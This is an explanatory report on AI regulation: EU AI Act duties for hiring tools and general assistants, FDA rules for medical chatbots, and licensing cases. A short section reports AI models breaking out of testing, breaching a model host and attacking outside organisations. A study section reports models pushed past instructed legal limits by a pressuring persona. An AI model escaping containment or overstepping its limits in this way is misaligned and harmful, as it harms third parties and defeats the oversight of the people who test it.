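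According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready. The preamble also explains a concession for products already on sale. If the toolmaker lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The concession benefits firms that launch early and make few changes to their products. It could also discourage a toolmaker from moving to a better model, since a new model might count as a significant change.

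The postponement also covers Article 25, because it is in the same part of the Act as the employer's duties. A toolmaker preparing for December 2027 therefore cannot yet insist on an agreement under paragraph 4 of that article. Until then, it has to choose a model and design its tests with only the general documents that Article 53 requires.

For now, the model provider has more duties under the AI Act than the toolmaker, reversing the usual asymmetry, because the provider's obligations apply first. The Commission can enforce those obligations with fines. The toolmaker has to do little more than support its staff's understanding of AI and obey the Act's general prohibitions, one of which bans most systems that infer emotions at work.

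The reversal does not help the applicant. Until December 2027 the Act requires nobody to check whether the tool shortlists fewer suitable women than men, because the model provider's enforceable duties concern other dangers. Equality and data protection law already apply, but mainly to the employer, which makes the hiring decision, and to whoever processes the CVs. The toolmaker still faces compliance costs before the deadline, since it will have to build its technical file and run its tests well in advance. Once the high-risk rules start, the tool will again be regulated more tightly than the model.

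### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission has begun to use its new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies.

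The Commission had no formal case open against OpenAI or Anthropic in early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information in October, asking in part whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

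The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The companies could reply that Article 2(8) excludes the activity from the whole Act, including Article 55.

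The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception hardly fits a model that broke out of a test, even though the attacks reached real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission may do better to ask which versions of the models were running, because the exemption covers only work done before a model's release. A company that was testing a model it already sold would find the exemption much harder to use.

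## Is a general assistant high-risk in EU law when people use it for high-risk tasks?

Suppose the chain of shops never buys the recruiting tool. Instead, one of its recruiters pastes the CVs of 200 applicants for a store manager's job into a general assistant, using the company's account, and asks for a ranking. The applicants run the same risk as before, because a similar model ranks them using the same documents. But this time no toolmaker is involved, and nobody has declared that the product is for hiring. Whether the provider's duties under the AI Act fall on the assistant's company or on the employer depends largely on one paragraph of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 and appears not to have finished.

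### From the prompt to the provider's duties

The recruiter can use the same assistant for both exempt and high-risk tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include several worked examples from recruitment. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), software that writes a job description from a recruiter's notes is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) adds that structuring CV data, detecting duplicates and planning interviews may also fall outside the high-risk class. Ranking candidates is high-risk because it scores people, and the exemption never covers profiling. This holds even if the recruiter reads every CV herself afterwards. Freshfields explains that human oversight is a duty for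 systems already in the class and doesn't change their purpose.

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's published materials and technical documentation. Suppose the assistant's website offers help with letters, spreadsheets and summaries and never mentions hiring. On a narrow reading, ranking job applicants is not part of the assistant's intended purpose, even if a customer uses it for that.

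Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that falls outside a system's intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. It is easy to predict that a recruiter will ask an assistant that reads documents to rank CVs. But this places no extra duties on the assistant's company, because foreseeable misuse matters mainly in the risk management that Article 9 requires for systems already classed as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition for leaving open whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. Article 3(12) seems to settle that in favour of the provider, at least until someone else becomes the provider.

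Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. CEE Legal Matters applied the rule to a case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company would have changed the system's purpose and might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer at the firm William Fry called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

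The rule's wording fits this case badly, because if the purpose is whatever the provider intends, an employer cannot modify it by typing a prompt. The rule makes sense only if "modify" includes giving the system a new purpose, and even then it is unclear how much use is enough. A company that writes a standard prompt for ranking applicants and tells all its recruiters to use it has clearly given the assistant a purpose, but it is much less clear that one recruiter does so on the company's behalf by trying the idea once, against company policy.

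An employer that did become the provider would have to test, document and register an assistant whose standing instructions and model it cannot inspect. Lawmakers meant Article 25(2) to help. The assistant's company stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The July amendment spelled out what this includes, as the European Commission sets out in the amended article:

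- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The European Union amendment also made a breach of this duty punishable on the same scale as a breach of the high-risk rules.

The assistant's company can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is loosely drafted. It disapplies all of paragraph 2, which, read literally, includes the sentence that ends the company's role as provider, so the recruiter's assistant would have two providers. But the exemption then mentions only cooperation and documentation, and lawmakers probably meant to lift only those duties. If the company refused an employer's request, the employer could still try the written agreement under paragraph 4, which has no such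 exemption. It would have to argue that the assistant is "used" in the employer's high-risk system, when the assistant is the whole of that system.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

All of this assumes that the assistant was not already high-risk, because Article 25(1)(c) covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". In paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission proposes to classify many general assistants as high-risk from the start.

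The paragraph covers systems with several purposes, including general-purpose systems. It applies when a company presents its system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. As evidence, it will look at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, as well as the materials that Article 3(12) lists.

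A ban in the terms of service does not keep an assistant out of the high-risk category if the company's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" effectively promotes the banned use. The company must describe any limit on use clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. Once the high-risk rules apply, an assistant whose terms forbid screening job applicants, but whose website shows a personnel department using it to sort CVs, would be a high-risk system.

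DLA Piper instead argues that the user decides what to do with a multi-purpose assistant, and so defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this for an organisation that directs a general system to a specific high-risk use. But it also reads paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and expects that companies may find this presumption hard to rebut. The two ideas lead to different answers in the recruiter's case unless the company has excluded hiring everywhere.

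| What the assistant's company has published | If paragraph 12 applies | If the user sets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims and no exclusion of high-risk uses | The assistant's company is the provider and the employer a deployer | The employer is the provider, and the assistant's company must cooperate |
| A ban on hiring uses in the terms of service, but recruitment examples in the advertising | The assistant's company is the provider, and the employer is a deployer that has broken the terms | The employer is the provider, and the assistant's company can cite its ban to refuse cooperation |
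| The same ban in all its materials | The employer is the provider, and the assistant's company need not cooperate | The same |

A side effect of paragraph 12 is that the duty to cooperate would almost never apply to a general assistant. A company that excludes high-risk uses everywhere has released itself from the duty, and one that does not is already the provider. The duty would apply mainly to companies that describe a few harmless uses of their product and never mention the rest.

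The employer could also bear the consequences of a wrong classification. The draft leaves classification to the provider, under the authorities' supervision, and Article 25(1)(c) does not specify whose classification counts. If the assistant's company wrongly decided that its product was not high-risk, it could argue that the system "has not been classified" as high-risk and that the employer had therefore become the provider.

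### Whether paragraph 12 would hold

Paragraph 12 has some support in the Act. Article 3(12) counts advertising as evidence of purpose, and a company that offers help with any task at work has offered help with hiring. Article 75(2) requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they have reason to think that a general-purpose system breaks the Act's requirements and deployers can use it directly for a high-risk purpose (European Commission, *Article 75*). Lawmakers apparently thought that the requirements could apply to such a system. The reading in which the user sets the purpose is harder to reconcile with the Act's words "intended by the provider". The preamble to the European Union amendment also describes a safety component's function as an intended purpose "determined by the provider".

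One can object that paragraph 12 treats foreseeable use as evidence of intended use. Two paragraphs earlier in the same draft, the Commission distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Lawmakers also treated the two separately in July, when they banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that the maker has not taken adequate measures to prevent. Lawmakers would hardly have needed the second test if intended purpose already included whatever a maker could foresee. They also could have written something like paragraph 12 into the Act itself. The Council's position of December 2022 would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose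 systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, but the final text left that out.

The part of paragraph 12 about promotion looks fairly safe, since a company that advertises recruitment examples has specified that use in the ordinary sense of the word. The part about silence is easier to challenge. A company that markets its assistant for letters and spreadsheets and never mentions hiring could reasonably object that the Commission is adding a test of capability to a definition of purpose. Freshfields already states the rule more cautiously, writing that such a purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, where the Commission wrote "will be" in its draft.

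The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. They are also not final. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission undertook to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it is unknown whether paragraph 12 will survive. If it does, it will matter even though it isn't binding, because national authorities will start from the guidelines and a company that departs from them will need written reasons to defend its choice.

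The guidelines on Article 25 seem to be further off. The Commission announced them in a footnote to the draft, Schnurr said in June that they were still in development, and the Commission's page on the article linked to none in late November. The recruiter's employer needs them at least as much as the final version of paragraph 12, because they should explain when a change of purpose makes a deployer the provider.

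The delay does little immediate harm because the high-risk duties for hiring don't start until December 2027. An assistant on sale by then could also benefit from the concession for existing products, though perhaps only until the company replaced its underlying model.

### Two supervisors for one ranking

The AI Office has exclusive authority over assistants whose makers also built the underlying model. That authority covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group, so the chain of shops, as a deployer, answers to its national authority. If the chain has become the provider, it is less clear who supervises it. The assistant's company still developed both the system and the model, and the AI Office's authority extends to "the providers of those systems", which could include the chain.

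If the national authority investigates the ranking and concludes that the assistant was high-risk, it cannot itself act against the assistant's company. Under the amended European Commission text of Article 75, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company and sets out the facts and the provisions it suspects the company of infringing. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, even if only to explain why it will not act. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can also ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

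These rules leave a smaller role for the joint procedure in Article 75(2). It probably matters mainly for assistants that are built on another company's model and supervised by national authorities. National authorities also remain responsible for some fields regardless of who made the model, including critical infrastructure and AI related to regulated products such as medical devices.

### When nobody is a deployer

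Private users, such as the person with chest pain, are not deployers under the European Commission's page of definitions. A sole trader who uses an assistant to rank candidates for her first vacancy is a deployer, but someone who asks it whether their partner sounded angry in a recording of a quarrel is not, even though inferring emotions from a voice is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

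If the user sets the purpose, nobody has any duties when the use is private. It would be strange to exempt private people from a deployer's modest duties and then give them a provider's, although "other third-party" in Article 25(1) might literally include the person with the recording. So either the assistant's company is responsible for this use or nobody is. Under paragraph 12, the company would be responsible as long as its materials were broad and did not exclude emotion recognition, but nobody would be if it excluded that use everywhere.

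The gap is narrower than it sounds for the high-risk uses the Act lists, because most of them are things employers, banks, schools and public authorities do to other people. It is much wider in medicine, where people often ask a general assistant about their own symptoms.

### What a company would have to write

To keep its assistant outside the high-risk class under paragraph 12, a company would have to forbid customers to filter, score or rank job applicants in its contract, usage policy, instructions and technical documentation. A general ban on "high-risk uses" would probably be too vague, because the Commission wants concrete limits. The website and sales presentations would have to be consistent with this ban, so the company would have to remove any ready-made prompt for comparing CVs. It also could not permit ranking on condition that a person reviews the result, because human review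 does not take a system out of the class. It would then have to do the same for the other seven areas on the list, which include education, law enforcement and border control.

Paragraph 12 doesn't oblige the company to make the assistant refuse high-risk requests. Refusals would still help the company's case, because the Commission gives weight to whether a use is feasible, but it would be hard to refuse only the right requests. A jobseeker who pastes in her CV and two friends' CVs and asks which is strongest makes much the same request as the recruiter. The distinction is even harder to apply in education. According to Freshfields, the draft generally treats marking as high-risk if it leads to a grade or qualification, but not if it only gives a student continuing feedback. A teacher and a student can submit the same essay with the same question, and nothing in the request would show whether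 the mark will count.

A company could write these exclusions however capable its assistant is, but doing so could mean losing customers. DLA Piper observes that many providers explicitly market general products for personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. They would have to give up that business or accept a provider's duties for it. Accepting those duties would mean showing that a single assistant ranks applicants fairly, assesses borrowers accurately and performs acceptably in every other listed use the company had not excluded.

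A company could spend less by splitting the product. It could sell a recruiting version that carries the full duties and keep a general version, stating in all the general version's materials that it must not be used for hiring. The general version might still rank the 200 CVs if the recruiter asked. Her employer, a chain of shops, would then be the provider, with no right to the company's cooperation under Article 25(2). The applicants' protection would depend on the employer noticing that it had acquired a provider's duties.

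## Why does a medical application need clearance when a general chatbot does not?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices need its permission before sale, and some software counts as a device. Most devices of moderate risk need clearance, which the maker gets by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A device with nothing comparable on the market goes through a longer review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval. A product that is not a device needs none of these. A person with chest pain could therefore get the same advice from an app the FDA has reviewed and from a general chatbot it has not.

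### Evidence of what a product is for

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The definition includes components, parts and accessories but does not mention AI. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a line quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics.

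The symptom application is a medical device because its maker offers it as a way to find out whether chest pain needs a doctor. Even if the model beneath it counts as a component, the model is a device only if it too is intended for medical use. A supplier that sells the same model to banks and shoe shops can argue that it has no such intention.

Under the FDA's rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Besides advertising, it can consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), from the law firm Sidley, lists further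 kinds of evidence, including internal company documents, consumer intent and a product's well-known uses and abuses.

A firm's knowledge that health care providers use its device in a new way does not by itself give the device a new intended use. This is the rule's one safe harbour, and it covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or has exempted from premarket notification. A general assistant has been neither authorised nor exempted, and a person who asks it about their chest pain is not a health care provider.

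On paper, the American test is wider than the AI Act's, which relies on the provider's own materials. A company whose logs are full of questions about symptoms would find it hard to convince the FDA that it was unaware of this use. It is less clear whether knowledge alone can turn an unauthorised product into a device, because under the rule such circumstances "may" show intent, so the FDA does not have to treat them as decisive.

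### Software for doctors and software for patients

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
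2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The symptom application fails the third condition because its user is a patient. The FDA states in the guidance that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

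Selling the application to emergency doctors would not qualify it for the exclusion. The agency reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision has too little time to check the software's reasoning, and that people under pressure tend to follow a machine's suggestion more readily. One of its examples of a device is software that reads a patient's heart-tracing report and enzyme results to identify a possible heart attack. A tool that gave a family doctor a prioritised list of tests for a less urgent complaint could qualify for the exclusion. Its maker would still need to explain, in plain language, what data the recommendations are based on and how well the recommendations performed in studies. That is difficult for a firm that knows little about how its supplier trained the model.

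The January revision relaxed the rules somewhat. In 2022 the FDA considered software a device if it offered a doctor a single recommendation with no alternatives. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) point out in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that this is a policy rather than a change in the law, so a later administration could reverse it.

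The new examples show that the change does little for software dealing with chest pain. The FDA will tolerate software that uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event for a doctor to consider. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a focus of FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency has not explained where it draws the line between those two cases.

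However, a device does not always need clearance. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* lists device functions that the agency does not currently intend to regulate. The list has included software that uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend a type of health care facility. A simple symptom checker may therefore reach the market without any review, in which case its maker would have little reason to complain that general assistants are treated more leniently. But the maker of an application that discusses one person's breathlessness and arm pain, then advises whether they are having a heart attack, would take a considerable risk by relying on the same policy.

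### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and offers help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In the Petrie-Flom Center's article, Quincy Martin, a student fellow there, and Alex Peile, a law student, argue that this disclaimer fails because the FDA may consider how customers use a product and how the company designed it, as well as how it is marketed. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. If it then releases a health product without safeguards against self-diagnosis, Martin and Peile regard that omission as part of the design, and therefore as evidence of intended use. They add that answers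 based on a person's own records look like medical judgements in a way that a page on WebMD does not.

The point about records is persuasive, because a company that asks for someone's test results expects to say something about that person's health. The point about safeguards is too broad. Any general assistant that answers questions about chest pain lacks a safeguard against answering them, so all such assistants would be medical devices, as would many other products that give people health information.

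However, the functions OpenAI advertises are mostly informational, and the FDA has recently given more weight to companies' claims. In 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure. It argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high blood pressure, so the product was a device even if WHOOP marketed it for wellness. The FDA abandoned that position in January 2026 in revised guidance on general wellness products. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now fall outside the device rules if the company intends the figures solely for wellness and meets several other conditions. Danzis and Dworkin, lawyers at a firm that advises device makers, describe this as a shift towards analysing claims.

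OpenAI cannot rely on the wellness guidance for everything its product does. The revisions concern sensors, and one condition is that the product's claims, functions and outputs must not prompt specific clinical action. Telling someone with chest pain to go to the emergency department prompts such action. Danzis and Dworkin also observe that neither January document addresses consumer medical chatbots.

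The FDA can treat one function of a product as a device and assess how the other functions affect its safety, so it would not have to regulate the whole of ChatGPT. The rule on intended use gives it room to treat ChatGPT Health's answers about symptoms this way. The case is stronger than it would be against an ordinary assistant because OpenAI built and named this product for health. But the agency had not regulated those answers as a device by September 2026, when MedTech Dive described commercial chatbots as outside its current remit.

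Martin and Peile think the FDA should be obliged to act, but American law makes that unlikely. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the agency to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Critics of health chatbots therefore need other means, such as suits alleging unlicensed medical practice.

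### How often general models behave like devices

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether general models stay within the exclusion for decision support when told to. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria as instructions, and added worked examples in one version. They asked for advice on preventive care and on emergencies in five fields, including cardiology and psychiatry.

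Both models' final answers on preventive care met the criteria. In emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's resembled the output of a medical device because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding examples did not change the overall rates. The researchers also posed as a desperate junior doctor who needed a direct answer. Without the examples, GPT-4 then gave device-like answers 80% of the time and Llama-3 36% of the time. With the examples, the rates were 68% and 76%. The advice was clinically sound, although some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained staff.

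GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current assistants would do the same. The test was also small, with a handful of scenarios and a few repetitions of each. Its more lasting result is that a written instruction to stay within the legal limits did not keep either model within them in emergencies, when an answer matters most.

The study measured what the models did, but whether a model counts as a medical device depends on what the company intends it for. A company could accept every figure and still reply that it never offered its model for emergencies. That reply would be weaker after the study's publication, since the FDA may consider what a company knows.

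### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its web page, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence makers should submit. The FDA also does not address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the agency published a first paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

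The paper begins by ranking risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it. According to Innolitics, the FDA ranks advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on this second axis and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain high, even though the software only provides information in both cases.

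Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an answer can direct action without words such as "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is also looking at conversations that start with general information and drift towards instructions, as one about a tight chest easily might.

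Under the law on intended use, a disclaimer in a product's advertising may keep it from becoming a device, but once it is a device, a disclaimer inside an answer may make no difference. Covington notes that the framework does not resolve which generative AI functions are devices, so the company behind a general assistant cannot tell from it whether these rules apply.

For products that are devices, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the finished product through standard tests. Innolitics lists ten elements, which cover safety, clinical skill, reliability across wordings and groups of patients, and how software behaves when it carries out tasks by itself. Testers of the symptom application would check whether it recognises an emergency quickly, asks the right follow-up questions, reassures people too readily,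 and gives the same advice when someone describes the pain differently.

The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It could test the device on old patient records, put it into "shadow" use in a clinic where nobody acts on the output, or run a prospective clinical study, which the FDA does not think every device would need. The pass mark could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice".

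The FDA asks how many cases such a test should include. Suppose the application correctly sends all 300 heart attack patients in a test to the emergency services. By a standard rule of thumb, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300), at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the maker would need to test it on about 3,000 heart attacks with no misses. An application that sent everyone with any chest pain to hospital would pass easily, so the FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as harm.

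Because tests of this size are expensive, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells the engineering and regulatory work that makers would need, strongly favours this trade and argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company. Lenz, who advises device makers, writes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. Under such a trade, some of the application's errors would be discovered only after patients had relied on it.

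It is unclear how much experience the FDA has with generative AI devices. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as a device that uses a large language model. The firm describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the department may not have counted it as a generative AI device.

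### The model inside the device

The FDA has proposed evaluating a generative AI device "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", rather than the model by itself (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The device's maker would therefore have to answer for the model inside it, even if another company built that model.

To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file, in which a model provider could give the agency confidential information about its model, such as the origin of the training data, known failures and results for different groups of patients. With the provider's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the way a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA about its ingredients without revealing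 them to the drug company that uses the capsule.

The master file would give model providers a confidential channel to a regulator, like the one Schnurr suggested for Europe, but it would not create an obligation like the one in Article 25(4). The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics). According to Hall Render, a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

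Updates are another difficulty, because a provider can change a model without the device maker asking. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how makers should detect changes to another company's model. A firm could repeat its tests every night, as Innolitics has proposed since 2024, or negotiate a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. A small firm would have as little bargaining power as the European toolmaker, and it would bear the cost of both the tests and the contract.

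### What the public told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, counts more than 500 submissions with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies making the tools are best placed to evaluate them. If that means the makers of finished devices, it matches what the FDA already expects before sale. It would change the difference in how products and their underlying models are regulated only if it also covered the companies that supply the models.

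The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model providers, wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise rank similar products differently. It also warns that sharp jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk.

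The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it, and gives the example of a tool that collects information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment. That example is fair, but it doesn't cover the person with chest pain, who may have no appointment and no way of judging the answer. In its letter, the Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it says suggests a general ability that no test has established, and prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. For a symptom application, the two approaches might lead to much the same tests.

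Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. This would directly address the unequal treatment of rival products, but the FDA would have to establish intended use from something other than marketing, or Congress would have to change the definition of a medical device.

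Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers also question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Lenz thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but those for monitoring afterwards may require new powers.

### The same products under EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also classifies software by purpose, treating it as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer's own materials establish that purpose, and for medical devices these include the label and the clinical evaluation. According to the preamble, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a health care setting.

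The Court of Justice took a similar approach under the earlier law in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), where a company objected that a rival was selling a system for recording electrical activity in the brain without certifying it as a medical device. The court held that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose. European law has no explicit equivalent of the American rule that lets the regulator consider what a company knows about its customers. A consistent disclaimer is therefore probably safer in Europe than in the United States, although companies behind general assistants have so far avoided medical device obligations in both.

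Europe is stricter about the symptom application. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on whether a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must check software in any of these classes. A missed heart attack can kill, so the maker should expect an outside assessment, even for a simple questionnaire that the FDA might not require clearance for. Needing this assessment also makes the application high-risk under the AI Act, once those rules apply.

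Onitiu and colleagues, who study the regulation of medical AI, found that specialised medical models keep general abilities outside their approved purpose. Fine-tuning a model on cardiology does not remove what it learned about skin or medicines in its original training. Someone who has used an approved application for chest pain could then ask it about a child's rash and receive a confident answer that no assessor has considered.

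The maker can use filters and instructions to block questions outside the device's scope, and one of the FDA's ten proposed elements would test whether the device stays within that scope when users try to get it to go further. The agency would also count excessive refusal as a failure. An application approved only for the chest could miss a heart attack if it refused to discuss jaw pain, which is one of the symptoms.

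## How have professional licensing rules been enforced against AI services?

US states reserve certain work, including law and medicine, for licence holders, and anyone else who does it commits unauthorised practice. The FDA starts from a product's intended use, but licensing law mainly concerns the work itself, so on paper it should apply to a general assistant as easily as to a specialised application that does the same work.

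### Unlicensed work and false advertising

States have broad definitions of the work reserved for licensed professionals. Nippon Life (2026), an insurer suing OpenAI in Illinois, quotes the state's definition of practising law, which includes preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

People may do their own legal work. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that this exemption doesn't cover work for others, so an unlicensed friend who drafted the same papers for them would break the law. Courts first justified the rule as a protection for clients. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, and spoke of protecting the litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began to do legal work without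 lawyers, which gave the profession a commercial reason to want such rules too. Illinois barred corporations from providing legal services in 1917.

Deceptive advertising is a separate wrong from unlicensed practice, and it depends on what a seller claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can commit either wrong without the other. If it sells flawless wills and truthfully advertises that unlicensed software drafted them, it deceives nobody but may still be practising law without a licence. A licensed law firm that invents its success rate deceives its clients but is not practising without a licence.

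### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay began selling subscriptions to American consumers in 2019 and charged $36 every two months during the period the FTC examined. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said the service could sue anyone "at the press of a button". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service offered demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders, claims for small claims courts and appeals against parking tickets. The company's website attributed a quotation comparing the robot favourably with human lawyers to the *Los Angeles Times*. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young people.

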